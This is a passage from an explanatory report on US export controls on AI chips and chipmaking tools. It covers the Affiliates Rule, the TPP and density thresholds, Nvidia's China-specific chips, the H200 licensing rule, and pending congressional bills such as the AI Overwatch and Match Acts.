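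The requirement binds foreign suppliers as well as American ones, and it applies whether the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. But a listing does not freeze the organisation's money or ban purchases from it, and foreign companies can still sell it goods that are not subject to the EAR. BIS can restrict those sales by adding a footnote to the organisation's entry, which applies one of the foreign direct product rules. Footnote 1, for example, applies to Huawei companies.

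The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. It covers any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that stakes held by different listed parties are added together, and that the companies a covered company owns are also covered.

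If a listed company, A, owns 60 percent of a holding company, B, then B is covered because A owns more than half of it. Suppose B owns 30 percent of a third company, C, and another listed company, D, owns 20 percent of C. B counts as if it were listed, so its whole 30 percent is added to D's 20 percent, and C is covered too because the total is 50 percent. If the stakes were multiplied along the chain instead, A's indirect share of C would be 18 percent, the total with D's stake would be 38 percent, and C would not be covered.

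If A reduced its stake in B to 49 percent, B would no longer be covered, and neither would C, because only D's 20 percent of C would count. This would be true even if A still chose B's directors, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. A company that stays above the threshold faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of its listed owners. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, these include the foreign direct product rules. So if C stayed above the threshold and D were a Huawei company, C would face the Huawei version of those rules, even though D owned only a fifth of it.

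The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS published an extension to 10 January 2027, matching an extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS left the rule's text unchanged and that the rule will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026.

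The suspension matters less for AI chips than for ordinary components, software and older tools. A listed company's subsidiary can often buy those other items without a licence, but the separate rule on companies with Chinese headquarters still applies to AI chips.

### Americans who work abroad

BIS also controls what Americans do. Since October 2022 it has barred "US persons" without a licence from helping factories in China make advanced chips, even if every machine involved is foreign and outside the EAR. Servicing a machine counts as help. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. Soon after the ban began, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

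The ban does not cover a subsidiary that an American company incorporated abroad, because the subsidiary is not a US person. In October 2023 BIS also exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries. That left the ban applying mainly to Americans employed by Chinese chip companies.

### One server, from Taiwan to Shanghai

Suppose a Californian company designs an AI processor above the US performance limits, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company builds it into a server priced at $300,000. A Malaysian firm buys the server and later offers it to a company in Shanghai.

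The server is not of US origin. If its controlled American parts are worth $30,000, or 10 percent of its value, the de minimis test does not make it subject to the EAR either. The processor's Californian design does not make the processor subject to the EAR. But TSMC makes it with American-derived equipment, and the advanced-chip version of the foreign direct product rule applies to every destination. The processor is therefore subject to the EAR and remains so inside the server.

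The Taiwanese company next has to check whether it needs a licence to ship to Malaysia. Before 19 November 2026, it generally needed one only if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it now needs one for any Malaysian buyer that does not belong to an American company. If the seller knows the server will continue to Shanghai, it has to treat the sale as one to China.

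Sending the server from Malaysia to Shanghai is a reexport, and the Malaysian firm needs a licence of its own. BIS would presumably refuse, because its easier review for the H200 and similar chips covers only shipments from the United States. If the Shanghai company is on the Entity List, the sale needs a licence for that reason as well.

The Malaysian firm cannot defend itself by showing that the sale broke no Malaysian law or that it never dealt with an American company. Under the EAR, complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with American law.

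### Whose jurisdiction?

Other governments have long objected to American claims of authority over foreign goods and firms. International law generally allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere, but neither basis gives the United States authority over a Malaysian firm selling a Taiwanese server to China.

The best-known statement of this objection came during the 1982 dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline. In June the Reagan administration extended its ban on supplies for the pipeline to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality. In September a Dutch court ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the American ban.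 The administration lifted the pipeline sanctions in November. Chinese officials now make much the same complaint about American "long-arm jurisdiction".

The United States replies that it can set conditions on access to its technology. No foreign company has to use American machines or software, and the United States could refuse to sell them at all, so it may sell them on the condition that products made with them are not sold to certain buyers.

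This argument is fairly strong for TSMC, which knowingly buys American tools and depends on continuing supplies. It is weaker for a factory that installed its machines years before BIS announced the conditions, and weaker still for the Malaysian firm, which bought a finished product from someone else. The 2024 tool rules stretch the argument furthest, because if a single chip inside a machine is enough to bring it under American jurisdiction, a manufacturer can hardly avoid that jurisdiction by choosing other suppliers.

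BIS's authority is open to question under American law too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR. BIS also supported a bill to give it power over remote access before it asserted that power in its November 2026 data-centre rule.

BIS sometimes defers to governments that adopt similar controls. An earlier provision applied American controls to certain lithography machines used to make advanced chips if they contained any American content, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. Japan added this equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. The threat of American jurisdiction gives allies a reason to pass their own rules, which their companies and courts are more likely to accept.

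### Why foreign firms comply

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020, although Huawei was one of its largest customers. Other customers could replace the lost revenue, but TSMC could not have kept its most advanced factories running for long without American machines, spare parts and software.

Most large technology companies face a similar choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a foreign company on the Entity List or issue an order denying it American goods, and a company that depends on those goods has little time to wait for a court to decide whether the order was lawful. Many such companies also have American customers, staff or investors. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule with import restrictions and new licence requirements for advanced chips.

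A government's diplomatic protest does not usually oblige its companies to make a sale. A European Union law forbids European firms to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover the chip controls. China can punish companies that comply with them, which makes the decision harder for those with large Chinese businesses.

Uncertainty also encourages compliance, because refusing a doubtful order is often cheaper than working out whether it is legal. A server maker often can't tell which machines made each component, so it has to rely on its suppliers. BIS publishes a model certificate that a supplier can use to confirm that its goods would be subject to the EAR if they went to particular buyers or places. The certificate is voluntary, and a company that relies on one must still investigate warning signs.

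These pressures work best on established companies that expect to keep needing American technology. A small reseller with no American suppliers, or a trading company set up for a single deal, has much less to lose.

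## Which chips may be sold to China: performance limits and licences

Working out whether an AI chip is powerful enough to need a licence for China is mostly arithmetic. BIS publishes the formulas, and any exporter can apply them to a chip's datasheet. Nvidia has also used them to design chips that stay within the limits, and BIS has tightened the limits in response. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licences for some chips far above those limits.

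### Two measures of a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the step an AI model repeats for every weight. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the speed on the datasheet by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on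 8-bit numbers.

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must ignore the faster speeds that some manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

The second measure allows for size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area includes every logic die (a piece of silicon that does the computing) made with the three-dimensional transistors found in nearly all modern processors. Without the density test, a company could split a forbidden processor into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could wire them together again. Each small chip would have a lower TPP than the original but about the same density.

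Control number 3A090 on the US control list uses both measures to sort data-centre chips into two tiers.

| Tier | First way to qualify | Second way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

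An exporter can ship some lower-tier chips to China without a full licence, after notifying BIS and waiting to see whether it objects. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both tiers unless their TPP reaches 4,800. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded that limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

The next table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published speeds for the standard server version of each chip. The B200 contains two large dies, and their combined area is an estimate.

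| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | Upper tier; narrowly meets both the 4,800 and the 5.92 limits |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Upper tier; far above both limits |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Neither tier; misses the 2,400 limit on TPP and the 3.2 limit on density |
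| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Upper tier; far above both limits |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | Upper tier; far above both limits |

The H100 and H200 have the same score because they use the same processor. The H200 differs only in its memory, which neither formula includes.

A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know a chip's TPP, and a dishonest designer could understate it. BIS therefore tells factories and packaging companies to presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometre process or finer belongs in the upper tier. A factory can overcome the presumption with specifications from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or by packaging the chip outside China and confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the November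 2026 rule disrupts business for designers in countries such as Israel, who cannot qualify as authorised and must wait for BIS's approval.

### Rule and redesign, 2022 to 2025

The first limit, in October 2022, covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. The data-rate condition was aimed at training, in which thousands of processors must keep sharing their results.

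Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection to other chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with its connection cut from 900 to 400, followed in 2023. Both were legal, and both kept the originals' arithmetic speed at the precisions AI uses. A slower connection makes training less efficient, but engineers can reduce the loss by having chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

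BIS responded in October 2023 by replacing the old test with the two simpler tiers, which do not include connection speed (Federal Register, 2023). The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the chips they were based on, so both now needed licences, which BIS was very unlikely to grant.

Nvidia's next design, the H20, used the H100's die with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off, which put its TPP 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. The large die also lowered its density, because the formula counts the whole area, including the disabled parts. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have put the H20 in the lower tier. Nvidia kept the full connection speed, which the rules no longer limited, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100 had.

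A published number lets honest exporters check their own products, but it also tells a designer exactly how much performance to remove.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

An H20 has 15 percent of the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. That is a reasonable comparison for training, because the chip can use each weight to process thousands of words of text before it needs the next one, and so spends most of its time on arithmetic.

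Running a finished model is different because the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each token. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can read them.

To generate each token for a single user, a chip must read all of a model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, this takes an H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 about half a millisecond, and the H100 does it nearly seven times faster. Both chips therefore spend almost all their time reading from memory, and the H20 can produce at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100.

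The H20 loses its advantage when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. Long conversations make memory matter more again, because the chip must also read stored data about everything each user has written so far. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for many everyday uses.

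BIS limited memory bandwidth only for high-bandwidth memory that is not already packaged with a processor. Since December 2024 it has controlled stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. A Chinese company that couldn't buy these stacks separately could still buy them inside an H20.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement by notifying the company directly and did not change the thresholds in 3A090. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had ordered. A similar requirement applied to AMD's MI308.

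In July the administration reversed course and told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20. Smugglers were still bringing more powerful chips into China at the time. In August President Trump confirmed an unusual condition, that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement.

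By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, if the US government received a 25 percent share, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

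The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The ceilings appear to have been set around AMD's chip, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 is well below both ceilings, while the B200 exceeds both and remains under a presumption of denial.

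For each chip model, the total TPP an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped for use in the United States since the model's launch. A company that had delivered 1.8 million H200s to American customers could send up to 900,000 to China. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. These two conditions prevent Nvidia from using the new route for another product like the H20.

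The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. It must name the Chinese buyer's intended remote users in China and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

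An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The testing must take place on US territory, which also gives the government a way to collect its 25 percent charge. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and Tang and Tran explain that the government collects the charge as a tariff when they do. The tariff is legally a tax on imports, but its purpose is to give the government a share of an export sale.

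Most of these conditions are easier to check before a chip leaves the United States than after it arrives in China. A laboratory can measure bandwidth, and Nvidia's sales records can show whether it has kept to the volume limit. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could reliably find out who uses a chip in a Chinese data centre, because buyers can redirect hardware after import and shell companies can hide the real user.

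### Approved, but mostly not delivered

Licensing decisions are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible fronts for chip smuggling.

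From December 2025 to May 2026, the US approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to China, about a quarter of those requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) adds about 150,000 for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and almost 100,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi were each approved to buy from both Nvidia and AMD.

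An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and an MI325X has about a third more. The approvals therefore covered chips with the combined TPP of at least 880,000 H100s, 55 times the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31 percent of the approved chips, a share that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called "astonishing". But the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list also mainly restricts business with the Pentagon. The January rule excludes companies on BIS's own Entity List and those that meet its definition of a military end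 user, so BIS could approve a company on the Pentagon's list without breaking its own rule. Still, BIS may not have looked closely enough at these buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation which found that some approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

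Few of the approved sales seem to have taken place. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. No public source gives a final count of the chips delivered, but it is probably a small fraction of the number approved.

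Chinese import policy is one reason for the gap. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese authorities were approving imports selectively and had warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they needed them. The authorities reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If 70 is the domestic share, a company that wanted 30,000 H200s would have to buy 70,000 Chinese chips.

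Such a condition could restrict imports more than the American volume limit does. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies that China would make fewer than 500,000. If Beijing applied the ratio to every buyer and counted chips one for one, imports could not exceed about 214,000, a quarter of the number that BIS approved.

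Weak demand was visible from the start. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting American strategy. Nvidia's halt may also reflect the cost of the American conditions and political pressure in November 2026, when the company's dealings with a customer under investigation for export violations came under scrutiny. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

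### Should the United States sell?

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Programmers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's tools, and moving it to a Chinese chip takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, fewer of them will switch, and Huawei will have fewer customers to help it improve its products. Kessler made a similar argument when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump's reasons were jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia can also spend the revenue on research into its next chips.

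Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. A million H200s could train several frontier models at once and serve many users. A chip sold for civilian work can also free another for the army.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. The argument that China would become dependent on American chips holds only if Huawei loses sales. But if Chinese companies want more chips than their own industry can make, they will buy everything Huawei produces and H200s as well. A rule that ties each foreign purchase to a larger domestic one makes replacement even less likely. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, while domestic production grows, but would not change Beijing's plan to become self-sufficient.

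Changes in American policy have also weakened the case for dependence on American chips. The United States barred H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved sales of a much stronger chip in December. After these reversals, a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on American supply, however good it thought the chips were.

The revenue argument has some merit but is weaker than it first appears. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, so Nvidia's research plans presumably do not depend on H200 sales there. When factory capacity is short, a chip made for China may also displace one that another customer would have bought, and the sale then adds little revenue. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't displace sales to American customers, but it does not protect buyers in other countries.

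The available evidence favours the opponents' argument about large sales. Actual sales have been so small that they can have done little to help Chinese AI companies or keep them dependent.

### Congress steps in

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before manufacturers could send them to China. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final text. The January rule includes a weaker protection, a certification that American orders will not suffer. A statute would bind BIS, which can change its own rule at any time.

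Mast's original version of the AI Overwatch Act would have let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The revised version would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern. Eastland describes the revised bill as Banks's latest effort and reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues call it permanent. The bill also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.

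Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, and Trump has repeatedly said China should not have them. For direct sales, the bill would therefore mainly stop him or BIS from changing course, as they did with the H20. A ban that starts at Blackwell would still let BIS license the H200.

Supporters chose to attach the bill to the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the defence bill almost regardless of what was in it, because he wants more military spending.

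The House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill in July 2026 by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators have since been reconciling the House and Senate texts. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. He was the last leader whose consent was needed. Eastland, citing people familiar with the private negotiations, reported on 4 December that the three bills had changed little and that leaders could release the full text within days.

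Both chambers must still pass the final package, and Trump must sign it. If the package fails before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the chip bills in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

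## Chipmaking tools: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

Limits on chip sales would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. South Korea's position is different because its two big memory-chip companies own factories in China and need American permission to equip them.

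### What the tools do

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. To make each layer, the factory deposits a thin film on the wafer, uses a lithography machine, or scanner, to project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etches away the film wherever the pattern leaves it uncovered. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and engineers need good inspection tools to tell which step is ruining the chips.

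Lithography usually decides how fine the pattern can be. The limit for a single exposure is:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25.

The best DUV scanners, called immersion machines, use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.28, they can print a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33, so it can print a half-pitch of about 13 nanometres even at an easier k of 0.32.

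The finest wires in a "7-nanometre" chip (the name is a marketing label) have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. A DUV machine cannot print them in one exposure, but it can in two. The factory prints and etches every second wire, 80 nanometres apart, then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the wires in between. Another method is to deposit a thin film on the sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process gives four walls. This method shifts much of the work to deposition and etching, so a factory without EUV also needs more tools for those steps.

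TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV alone in 2018. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, did the same for a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023.

Repeated exposure slows production. If ten layers of a chip each need three exposures, a scanner that exposes 300 wafers an hour can finish those layers on only 10 wafers an hour, compared with 30 with one exposure per layer. Repeated exposure also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. If each of the 20 extra cycles ruins 1 percent of the chips, only 82 percent survive. The main danger is misalignment, because a pattern that lands a few nanometres off can join two wires that should be separate. Export rules therefore classify scanners partly by overlay, the accuracy with which they align one pattern with another.

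Memory factories depend more on etching and deposition. To make HBM, the stacked memory in AI processors, a factory etches thousands of vertical holes through each chip, fills them with metal and stacks the chips. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, needs narrow holes through more than a hundred layers. Some makers etch these holes at very low temperatures, which is called cryogenic etching.

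### How the allies' controls developed

The 2019 decision on EUV came about through diplomacy. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship a machine to a Chinese customer, and the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion column, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the licence lapse without ever formally refusing the sale, and ASML has not delivered an EUV machine to China since.

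In October 2022 the United States went much further without waiting for its allies. BIS restricted tools for Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or finer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had to stop supplying and servicing those factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue.

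The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023. In July Japan began to require licences for 23 types of tool used in cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The rule does not name China, but it makes exports easier to 42 friendly countries and territories that do not include China. The Dutch rule took effect in September. It covered some deposition tools and immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models. A year later the Netherlands took over licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, and in April 2025 it added more inspection tools.

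Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee also found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign suppliers, including ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three American toolmakers. China has been the world's largest market for chipmaking tools for four years in a row. The five leading suppliers' sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to figures from a congressional investigation that Amuse on X cites.

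Stockpiling explains only part of this. ASML could not fill many Chinese orders while demand elsewhere was strong. It filled them in 2023, when other customers cut back. Many of the machines also went to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

The December 2024 package covered more tools and HBM itself, and BIS's HBM limit covers every kind now in production. According to the House Select Committee, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of working memory, has not reached mass production of HBM. Controls on the finished memory therefore matter most now, while controls on etching and deposition tools affect how soon CXMT can supply a substitute.

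### Gaps between factories

The EUV ban applies to the whole of China, but most other controls depend on which factory the equipment is for. A Chinese company can still obtain some older immersion scanners for a factory that makes mature chips, although the same machines can make 7-nanometre chips through repeated exposure.

The seller has little control over a scanner after delivery. Supporters of tighter rules worry that companies buy equipment for their older factories and later move it to more advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). If two factories share a site or an owner, the move may be short and hard to detect. American officials need Chinese permission to inspect a factory, may wait months for it, and visit under escort.

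A factory can also become advanced after it has bought its tools, so it may already have everything it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced. The House Select Committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai factory. Neither the Entity List nor allied controls covered that factory.

Components are another gap, because allied controls apply mainly to complete machines. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML scanners well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production, using parts from the second-hand market and engineers from outside firms. Chinese toolmakers' own machines also contain foreign components, such as the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat and the generators that power the plasma in an etching tool.

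### Who may service the machines

American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when their own governments would no longer let them sell the same machines. This gap is large because modern scanners need constant calibration, software updates and new parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both companies keep full-time staff at customers' factories, and that some experts think the tools would all stop working within a year without those staff.

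FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a ban, gives a slower estimate. It thinks ending service and tightening controls on sales of the best DUV machines could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who do the work are Chinese, hired locally by ASML, Tokyo Electron or their subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people. But some specialists come from abroad, and former employees would lose access to the manufacturer's software and advice.

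Parts are probably a bigger problem. A DUV scanner's laser wears out and has to be replaced. The main suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Depending on how officials wrote the rules, a ban on servicing by ASML might not stop either of them from selling a laser to the factory. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might offer a replacement, though probably a worse one. Nobody has yet tested how long a large advanced factory can keep foreign scanners running on its own, so estimates of one year or several are guesses.

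### The Match Act

The Match Act, which would write tool controls into law, is meant to close these gaps. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill on 13 April. Both bills have co-sponsors from both parties.

Officials would first list the tools and components that China cannot make itself. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a tool would stay off the list only if producers in China or other restricted countries could meet 75 percent of demand from all the restricted countries, with machines that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to use. The list would have to include every immersion DUV scanner regardless of this test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware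 Act* (2026) would cover these scanners whatever their overlay, including older models.

The listed tools could not go to any Chinese-owned factory, even one that makes only mature chips. This countrywide ban would remove the need to prove what a particular factory does or where a machine ends up. It would not apply to factories that foreign companies already own and operate in China.

A wider ban would cover SMIC, CXMT, the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), Hua Hong and Huawei, along with all their factories, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures. It would also cover Chinese toolmakers. None of these companies could receive anything that the United States can bring under its export rules, which would include almost any foreign tool or component. The ban would therefore apply to Huali without officials first having to prove that its factory was advanced.

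The original bills would also require a licence to service any such item in these factories, and officials would have to refuse the licence. The bills' definition of servicing covers remote troubleshooting, training and software updates.

American diplomats would ask allied governments to adopt the same controls. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, BIS would have to extend American controls to that country's companies, through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American parts they use. If the ally later adopted controls with the same practical effect, BIS could lift the extended controls. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

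The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of H.R. 8170 by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies more time and softened several provisions.

| Provision | Original House bill | Senate bill | House committee version |
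|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Condition for extending US controls | An ally has not matched them | An ally has not matched them, diplomacy has failed, and delay would harm US security | An ally has not matched them |
| Review of applications to sell listed tools | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
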